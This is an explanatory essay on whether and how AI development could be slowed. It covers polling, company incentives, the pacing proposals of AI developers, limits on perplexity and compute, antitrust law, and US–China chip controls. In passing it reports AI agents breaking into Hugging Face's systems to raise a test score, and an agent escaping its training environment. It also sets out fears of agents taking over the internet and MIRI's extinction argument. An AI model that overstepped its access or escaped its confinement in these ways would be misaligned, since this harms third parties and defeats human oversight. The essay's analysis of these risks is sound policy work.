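The size of the majority supporting a pause in AI research varies with the wording of the poll question. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults about a six-month pause on some AI research, and 51 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it. YouGov had recently found between 58 and 61 per cent in favour, using wording that Rethink Priorities considered less neutral. Neither majority was overwhelming, and both polls are now more than three years old.

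In Culpepper's theory, how strongly people feel matters more than how many agree. Suppose 70 per cent of voters want slower AI, but only one in 50 of them would change their vote over it, which would move 1.4 per cent of all votes. If 10 per cent want faster AI and one in five of them would change their vote, they would move 2 per cent. A candidate who wanted to win would side with the smaller group. Polls that measure only agreement can't detect this. A better poll would measure what people would give up for slower AI, such as a useful product or a candidate they otherwise liked.

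### From local anger to slower AI

The data-centre votes show that organised residents can beat very rich companies, but not that the same residents would vote to slow AI. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres come up at almost every door. But people can object to their bills and to a nearby data centre and still use ChatGPT at work.

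Politicians can answer many of these complaints without limiting AI. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio welcomed data centres when he was the state's lieutenant governor, but later sponsored a bill to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. Such a rule would make computing more expensive, though perhaps not by much. If electricity and grid charges made up a tenth of a data centre's costs, raising them by half would add 5 per cent to the total. Voters who cared about their electricity bills would be satisfied, and developers could keep training stronger models.

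Companies can also avoid local rules by moving projects to a friendlier state. After the election, some leading House Democrats called for a national moratorium on new data centres, Planetizen reported. This would prevent such moves, but companies could still build abroad. It would also face opposition from President Trump, who has said that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor".

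Public anger may fade too. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which people become alarmed about a problem, learn what solving it would require, and gradually lose interest. But opposition to nuclear power lasted for decades. Several moratoria will soon expire, which will help show whether opposition to AI lasts. The pause in Memphis ends in early March 2027, the extended pause in Edmond, Oklahoma, ends at the end of June, and New York's one-year pause ends in the summer. If officials let these lapse without much protest, the opposition was probably weaker or briefer than it looked in November.

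But laws can outlast the anger that produced them. A town that has banned data centres must vote again to allow them, and existing policy usually survives. The election may also have changed what legislators fear. White argues that much of the crypto committees' influence in Congress came from their reputation for ending careers, which they have now damaged. Leading the Future wanted the same reputation, and Bores's defeat still supports it, but legislators considering a safety bill can now cite South Carolina as a counterexample.

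Voters' interest in data centres could help those who want to slow AI if governments tied approval of the largest sites to how developers train and test their models. Local governments have so far mostly asked about land, water, noise and electricity. Rules on models are more technical and attract less attention, so on Culpepper's account companies have a better chance of shaping them.

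## Can AI companies slow down while they compete?

A frontier developer could postpone its next training run without waiting for voters or a new law. But if rivals kept going, it might lose customers, staff and investors to them, so its choice depends on what it expects them to do. The table illustrates this with invented payoffs for two companies, A and B. The number before each comma is A's gain, and the number after it is B's.

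| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows, company A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. Both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by slowing together. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the AI companies. Promising to slow doesn't solve the problem, because each company still gains by breaking its promise.

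These payoffs leave out the danger of racing. Suppose that if either company races, it risks a disaster that would hurt both. Each company's expected loss is the probability of the disaster times the harm it would suffer, say 2 units. Suppose also that the risk is the same whether one company races or both do.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

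A now does better by slowing if B slows (3 instead of 2), but still does better by racing if B races (−1 instead of −2). Both companies can slow out of self-interest if each trusts the other to slow. With these numbers, A should slow if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If the expected loss were 4, a 25 per cent chance would be enough, and if it were 1.25, A would need to be 80 per cent sure. Verification can give A that confidence.

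Trust is harder with more companies. If A had five rivals and each was independently 90 per cent likely to slow, the chance that all five would slow is only 59 per cent.

The result also depends on assuming that a second racer adds no danger. If each racing company added its own expected loss of 2, A would do better by slowing down even while B raced. Companies that fear a disaster but keep racing probably think that they add little to the risk, that they can make the race safer by taking part, or that other people would bear most of the loss.

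*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a fuller model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can give up some safety for speed. Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can raise the risk of disaster. More surprisingly, letting teams know how advanced each one is can also raise it. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to drop its precautions to catch up, and a leader that knows this has a reason to drop some of its own. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, though, so this result applies to revealing how advanced a company is, not to checking whether it has kept a promise.

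### The 2023 pause letter

In a March 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for six months. The letter gathered more than 50,000 signatures in under two months.

Almost none of the early signatories who responded to Struckman and Kupiec (2023) for *Why They're Worried* had signed the letter with much hope that developers would stop. The pair emailed 143 signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Many of those who responded wanted to get the attention of regulators and the public, and some hoped to give companies an excuse to be careful. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". Benjamin Kuipers, another computer scientist, thought a pause unlikely partly because the companies did not trust one another to stop. The sample is small and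 includes only people who supported the letter, who might be expected to have more confidence in it than others.

The companies did not pause. In May 2023, well within the six months the letter asked for, Google announced that it was training Gemini, its rival to GPT-4. Elon Musk signed the letter the same month he set up his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the letter influenced that decision. The letter probably had more effect on what executives were willing to say. Two months after it appeared, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

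Dario Amodei of Anthropic thinks the pause proposed in the 2023 letter made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models were then too weak to act as agents or seriously deceive anyone, so Amodei writes that studying them for those dangers would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. That is a fair objection to a pause for technical research, but the letter also called for stronger regulators and auditors, which governments could have started building without better models to study.

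### Amodei's September proposal

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios, Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that companies might "have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. That July, AI workers published their statement asking for tools to slow development.

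In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because developers were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that a group of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it making models safe.

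He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, though rivalry with China complicates this. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

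Embedded evaluators could help solve the trust problem by shortening the time a company can cheat undetected. Suppose the payoffs in the table without a shared loss arrive every month for a year, and that a company starts racing as soon as it discovers that its rival is doing so. If both companies stayed honest, each would get 36 over the year. A company that cheated would get 4 a month until its rival found out and 1 a month afterwards, so it would come out ahead only if the cheating stayed hidden for more than eight months. An evaluator working inside the company should notice a secret training run sooner than that. However, if a few months' lead were enough to win the race for good, the discovery would come too late.

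Karpf doubts that such evaluators would be independent. He asks who would pay them, given that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn much less, he expects many to apply for jobs at the company they are inspecting. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron, and points out that bank supervisors have power only because the state gives it to them. This is a strong objection to relying on evaluators to stop a company, but a weaker one if they only have to tell rivals and the public the truth. Even then, they must be free to publish bad news without the company being able to dismiss them for it.

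Altman and Musk both responded favourably within days. OpenAI also agreed to accept evaluators, according to EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), but President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from its closed training environment. The company says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". The pause shows that a developer can stop for a time while its rivals continue, though OpenAI was responding to an incident, not acting as part of an agreement.

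### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but now outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Companies would also have to wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger new model to improve future ones. The law would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved too (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

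He also announced steps Anthropic was taking by itself. It had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to make the model's weights harder to steal and to improve its alignment, meaning how well the model follows people's intentions and values. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, beyond the dozens already moved, and might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and agreed to try a 14-day version of the waiting period.

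A six-week delay to one training run delays AI progress by less than six weeks. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause, thinks they will make up nearly all of it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, although the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

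That model simulates a feedback loop in which AI systems do more and more AI research, producing better systems that speed up research further. The effect of a delay in such a loop depends on how much research the company loses while it waits. Suppose the postponed model would have made Anthropic's research 6 per cent faster. Anthropic would then lose about two and a half days of research by working without it for 42 days. The company can also apply whatever it has learned since November to the run that starts in January. Customers might still receive the new model six weeks late, so Amodei and the AI Futures Project could both be right about different delays.

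A waiting period does more, because it applies to every new model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) explain that research continues with an older model during each wait, but each wait also delays later models. They used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far beyond human ability. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate the effect of a stricter rule, under which companies would use at most 15 per cent of their computing power for research on stronger models and independent auditors would check their figures.

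| Measure | Estimated delay | Until | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks | AI can fully automate AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
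| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months | AI can fully automate AI research | Lifland |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capability research | About a year | Rapid self-improvement | Larsen and Dean |

These figures all come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so they are less independent than they look. Lifland describes his waiting-period estimates as medians of wide ranges. He also assumes that a 60- to 90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover even small improvements, which favors the proposal. If AI speeds up research less than the group expects, dangerous capabilities would probably arrive later, but holding a new model back from research would also achieve less.

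The ranking of the measures is more believable than the exact number of days. A continuing limit on research should delay AI more than postponing one training run, and only the cap on computing comes close to the extra year or two Amodei wants. Anthropic also made changes besides the delay. Moving more than 100 people out of the teams that build its models could slow those teams too, and better security would be useful even if it saved no time.

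### What should a limit measure?

Agreeing to slow down is only useful if companies can tell whether they are doing it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in November that nobody knew what pacing meant in practice. Four days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

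A model predicts text one piece at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If it always gave the correct piece a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, and if it always gave one in four, its perplexity would be 4. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on capability would forbid a perplexity below a certain level. Developers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

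On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the limits should start, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that crossed one. Without a checker or a penalty, the proposal does nothing to solve the trust problem.

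Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects to basing a limit on loss, because loss is measured after pretraining and doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems and behaving well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and attributes most of the difference to reinforcement learning.

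Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's published scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed much of the progress that followed. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because models divide text into pieces differently and learn from different data.

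Kaplan also worries that developers under a limit could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or spend the time finding better training methods to use once the limit rose. They could also cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly, so its score would make it look weaker than it was.

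These are good reasons not to rely on perplexity alone, but a limit could still slow AI considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight models built on base models of equal perplexity. Their capabilities still improved, about half as fast as those of the leading open-weight models. If closed models followed the same pattern, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit, with an uncertainty range of 16 to 34 months. That is a much longer delay than Anthropic's. The delay would probably be shorter in practice, because developers who could not improve pretraining would work harder on everything else. Ivanov also isn't sure the pattern would hold for closed models.

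Larsen and his co-authors similarly conclude that a perplexity limit would help, but that other measures, preferably caps on computing, would help more. Their group is also sceptical of Amodei's alternative, which would let a company continue once it had shown that its safeguards were adequate. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to prove that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors under pressure to let development continue would therefore end up approving weak arguments. A rival can check a number more easily than a judgement, so even a crude number may do more to build trust. The most promising approach would combine a limit on computing, which auditors can count, with tests of what the finished models can do.

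Publishing scores without an agreement could backfire. Pachocki acknowledges that his figures show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of knowledge makes a race more dangerous. The risk is worth taking if the figures lead to a limit that companies can check, but much less so if each company only learns how far behind it is.

### Do the proposals protect the leaders?

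Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they become inconvenient. He adds that Amodei would have delayed Anthropic's share offering if he were worried enough. EconoTimes republished a similar argument from The Conversation that a slowdown could postpone stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, and that expensive safety standards could keep smaller companies from catching up. A slowdown could also give companies a respectable excuse if progress was stalling anyway.

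The idea that progress was stalling does not fit the evidence well. Judging by OpenAI's perplexity scores, pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3, and Anthropic's loss has kept falling too. The argument about smaller rivals is stronger, but it depends on the rule. If a company is three months behind the leader and a rule halves everyone's speed, the company will need six months to reach the leader's present level, so the leader's advantage lasts twice as long. If the rule stops everyone at the leader's present level, the company catches up in three months and the advantage disappears. A waiting period is closer to the rule that halves everyone's speed, and OpenAI's limits are closer to a ceiling. A leader trying only to protect its position should therefore prefer waiting periods.

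Fixed costs also favour large companies. A $50 million bill for audits would be less than 0.1 per cent of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate, but half the revenue of a company earning $100 million. Legislators can avoid most of this problem by applying the rules only to companies that train frontier models.

Karpf accused Amodei of wanting the industry to regulate itself. Amodei's November essay partly answers this by asking for a law that would let government block a company's releases and even its internal training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports Amodei's further views that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. A company that wanted only to keep out competitors would have little reason to ask for either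 policy. But the essay doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, and the company's lobbying on an actual bill will be better evidence of what it wants.

### Is antitrust law in the way?

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to delay better products could look like one. Companies risk large fines, and customers who sue successfully can recover three times their losses. Amodei therefore says that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

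The legal scholar Nicholas Felstead argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that fear of antitrust cases may discourage companies from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when this would clearly help the public. He later wrote in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that the law might also prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested. A good purpose is not always a defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

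Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and argue that companies can hold safety talks without an exemption. Their suspicion has some historical support. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled without a trial. An exemption that lets competitors delay dangerous technology could also let them delay useful technology, or disguise discussions of prices and customers as safety talks.

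Separating the kinds of cooperation narrows the disagreement between the two sides. Each company can publish its safety research, invite evaluators and postpone its own training without an agreement. Companies can also lobby together for a law, and can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a joint project. Hanley and Rao are therefore right that much safety work needs no exemption. A binding agreement between competitors to limit the pace of development is riskier, and Felstead's concern seems justified there. But if Congress set the limit itself, the companies would be obeying a law instead of making a private agreement, and would not need a broad exemption. If Congress set no limit, an exemption that covered only specific safety limits and required a government official at the talks would be safer than a general one.

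### When restraint becomes expensive

Companies may also give up on slowing down as soon as it puts them at a disadvantage. EconoTimes cites Boeing, which hid the limitations of the 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped that commitment in February 2026. Kaplan told Time that it made little sense for one company to bind itself while its competitors raced ahead. The payoff tables predict this reasoning when a company does not trust its rivals.

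Anthropic's current delay is weak evidence that this has changed, because it may have cost the company very little. Its shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. Rumours of a breakthrough in cryptography at Anthropic were also circulating, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed the delay, but they clearly did not panic. Computing power is also scarce, so Anthropic can use chips that are not training a new model to serve paying customers. A harder test would come in January if Anthropic were still dissatisfied with its safeguards and a rival had just released a better model.

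Amodei argues that caution can bring rewards. Thousands of candidates have considered jobs at Anthropic, and he asks those who join because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but objects that Anthropic has to build ever stronger models to stay in the lead, which pushes its rivals to do the same. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field and that a company can influence others without being ahead, though less strongly.

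In the payoff table without a shared loss, racing earns a company 1 unit more than slowing, whatever its rival does. If caution attracted good staff and loyal customers worth more than 1 unit, both companies would slow without having to trust each other. A fine of more than 1 unit for racing would have the same effect, as would a fine of more than 2 if regulators caught only half of the offenders. Fines are a more reliable incentive than rewards from recruits or customers, but governments can enforce them only against companies within their jurisdiction.

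## Can governments limit AI development across rival countries?

American officials often object that a slowdown at home would give China the lead. They assume that China would keep going, that a lead in AI is decisive, and that neither government could check whether the other had kept a promise to slow down. If China slowed too, the United States would keep its lead. If a lead brought only a temporary advantage, the added safety might be worth losing it. And if inspectors could check compliance, the two countries could slow down together.

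### Where Washington and Beijing stand

After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China "and, frankly, I want to keep it that way", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. Open Magazine's *AI’s Brake War* also quotes him: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the country lose its competitive edge. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to answer for what they create, but also to stay ahead.

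Beijing rejected a slowdown too. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, condemned calls for one as "fearmongering". Qi, a writer for the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China. State media are weak evidence of what Chinese officials privately think, but Amodei gave those officials grounds for suspicion by also warning in his essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world.

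The two governments have still agreed on more than these statements suggest. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to create a channel for reporting serious incidents. Their official texts, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for it. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

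Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails. By 10 November, Bessent expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They discussed superintelligence but not how to define it, which any limit on it would require. New American restrictions on China's access to chips took effect the same day.

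Neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow down. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thinks Beijing's refusal reflects its present relations with Washington and may not last. He suggests in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) that China could change its position if its companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. This is plausible, but nobody can count on it when making plans.

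### What would a slower country lose?

The consequences of a unilateral American slowdown depend on the size of the American lead. The best Chinese open-weight model, made by Moonshot AI, is about three months behind the best released American models. If American developers stopped for six months and Chinese developers continued at their current speed, China would catch up after three months and finish three months ahead. But Chinese companies partly rely on distilling better models, and if their progress slowed by half once they had none left to distill, they would finish only about six weeks ahead.

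If the United States alone paused for six months, it would therefore probably lose its lead, at least among released models. If every American company instead copied Anthropic's delay and lost the full six weeks, the country would still be about seven weeks ahead. The China argument is much stronger against a long pause than against the modest delays that companies have tried.

It is harder to say whether the lead matters that much. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years after 1945, but that did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. AI could be different if it speeds up AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. A lead that gave one country lasting military control would also frighten other countries. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage a rival's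 AI projects to prevent such a lead. The race therefore becomes more dangerous the more decisive people think a lead is, which gives both governments more to gain from an agreement they can verify.

### Why governments would start with chips

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that one reason to regulate AI through its hardware is that chips are physical objects, while algorithms and model weights can be copied and shared digitally. A government that controls the supply of chips can deny them to particular buyers, but it has little hope of keeping ideas from them.

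Very few companies can make the best chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes nearly all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Large data centres are easy to find because they use so much electricity. One with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a design from 2022, needs about 140 megawatts, as much as roughly 115,000 American homes. An inspector who knows the number and speed of a company's chips can calculate the most computing it could have done in a month.

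Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which controls are desirable. They warn that monitoring chips could threaten privacy, leak trade secrets and concentrate power in whoever does the monitoring. Some dangerous specialised models also need little computing power, so controls on chips would miss them.

### How a limit on training compute would work

The computation used to train a model is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each performs per second and by the length of the training run. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 per cent of that. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The European Union's AI Act already places extra duties on developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, but it does not limit how large a model they can train.

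To enforce a limit, governments could keep a register of chips, make data-centre owners report large training runs, and send inspectors to compare those reports with computer logs and electricity use. Sastry and colleagues also discuss stronger methods, such as chips that cannot connect to one another in large groups, or that cannot start a large run until several parties approve it. Some of these ideas still need basic research.

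Telling training apart from ordinary use would be one of the inspectors' harder jobs. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing answers for the developer to score, which looks a lot like answering customers. Inspectors would need to see what the chips were computing as well as how busy they were, and companies would resist giving them that access.

A fixed limit on computing also weakens as algorithms improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, which measures trends in AI, estimated that the computing language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, a developer that stayed at the limit for two years could then train a model that would have taken eight times as much computing at the start.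 Researchers use the term "effective compute" for computing adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

| Time for the computing needed to halve | Gain per year | Effective compute under a fixed limit after two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 20 times |
| 8 months (central estimate) | 2.8 times | 8 times | 180 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times | 4,100 times |

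The rate of improvement may be higher now that AI does much of the research. If it doubled, the gain after two years would be 64-fold. But Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that most of the past improvement came from methods that help large models far more than small ones. A low limit would then weaken more slowly than the table suggests, because it would keep developers at model sizes where the best methods help least.

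Even if algorithms improve at the central rate, a limit would considerably slow the growth of effective compute. Developers have recently increased the computing in their largest training runs about fourfold a year. Without a limit, that growth and better algorithms would together increase effective compute 128-fold in two years, compared with eightfold under a limit. To stop growth entirely, governments would have to cut the limit to an eighth of its level every two years.

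### What American export controls have done

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, which makes its controls the best available evidence on limiting a rival's computing power. The policy has changed so often that its effects are hard to isolate. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, and the Trump administration declined to enforce it four months later. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful chip. Chinese companies then had to wait several months to order it, and only certain institutions could, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*.

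The controls seem to have kept China short of chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, a smaller share than before, though the estimate leaves out some chips. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chipmaker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it cannot get enough fast memory. A Huawei AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

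Chinese chip makers have nevertheless taken much of their home market. According to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Nvidia's share of that market has fallen from 90 per cent before the controls to less than 60 per cent. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links tighter controls to faster Chinese chip production, and argues that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to build more efficient models. Beijing's efforts to reduce its dependence on foreign chips began years before 2022, so the controls probably only sped them up. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until 2030, while Tom's Hardware puts the present gap at five to ten years.

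The effect on Chinese models has been much smaller. Companies with a twentieth of the world's AI computing power were only three months behind the frontier in December 2026. They managed this partly by renting chips abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for the Chinese technology company Alibaba. They also copied American models, which Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) describes as a way to undercut the chip controls. A follower also needs fewer resources than the leader because it already knows which methods work.

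The rule of 19 November 2026 targets rented chips. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). Suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

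"Significant" means more than 12 million units of processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Together, they could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days, roughly an eighth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A Chinese company could rent smaller amounts in several places, but according to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network, which a large training run would require. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain a licence, so the full effect won't appear before mid-February 2027.

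People familiar with Moonshot's plans told The Business Times that the company, which usually puts out a major release every six months, could take a year or more between releases if it lost all its overseas computing. With a year between releases, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three, even if each release were as close to the frontier as before. Another Chinese company, Z.AI, missed its November target for releasing a new flagship model, and one source partly blamed American companies' better defences against distillation. These sources are anonymous, and a company that is behind schedule has good reason to blame Washington. But their account fits the evidence that Chinese developers depend on both rented chips and American models.

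If the Chinese models remain about three months behind through 2027, the new rule will have achieved little. If the gap grows to a year, that would show that compute limits can hold back even skilled and well-funded developers. Either way, a limit that both governments accept should work better than export controls, because Chinese officials would help enforce it. But the controls make such an agreement harder to reach, because they support Beijing's belief that Americans talk about safety to keep China behind.

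### The case for an international halt

Some researchers think that no country can safely win this race. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers train an AI system rather than design it piece by piece, so they cannot choose what goals it ends up with. A system far more capable than people would probably pursue goals nobody intended, and would use resources that people need to live. In their view, developers could not learn from the first serious failure, as engineers normally do, because it would kill everyone.

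If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an American superintelligence would be as deadly as a Chinese one. That removes the reason to race, but a halt by one country would protect nobody, so they want a worldwide ban. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They also want governments to be willing to destroy a data centre that defies the ban, by military force if nothing else works.

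In November 2025, MIRI published a draft international agreement that the United States and China would lead. It would forbid training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the estimated total for GPT-4. Owners of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The draft exempts ordinary computers and smaller groups of chips because even 16 H100s, running continuously, would take about five years to reach the training limit. It would also restrict research into more efficient training methods, since these would let developers train more capable models without exceeding the limit.

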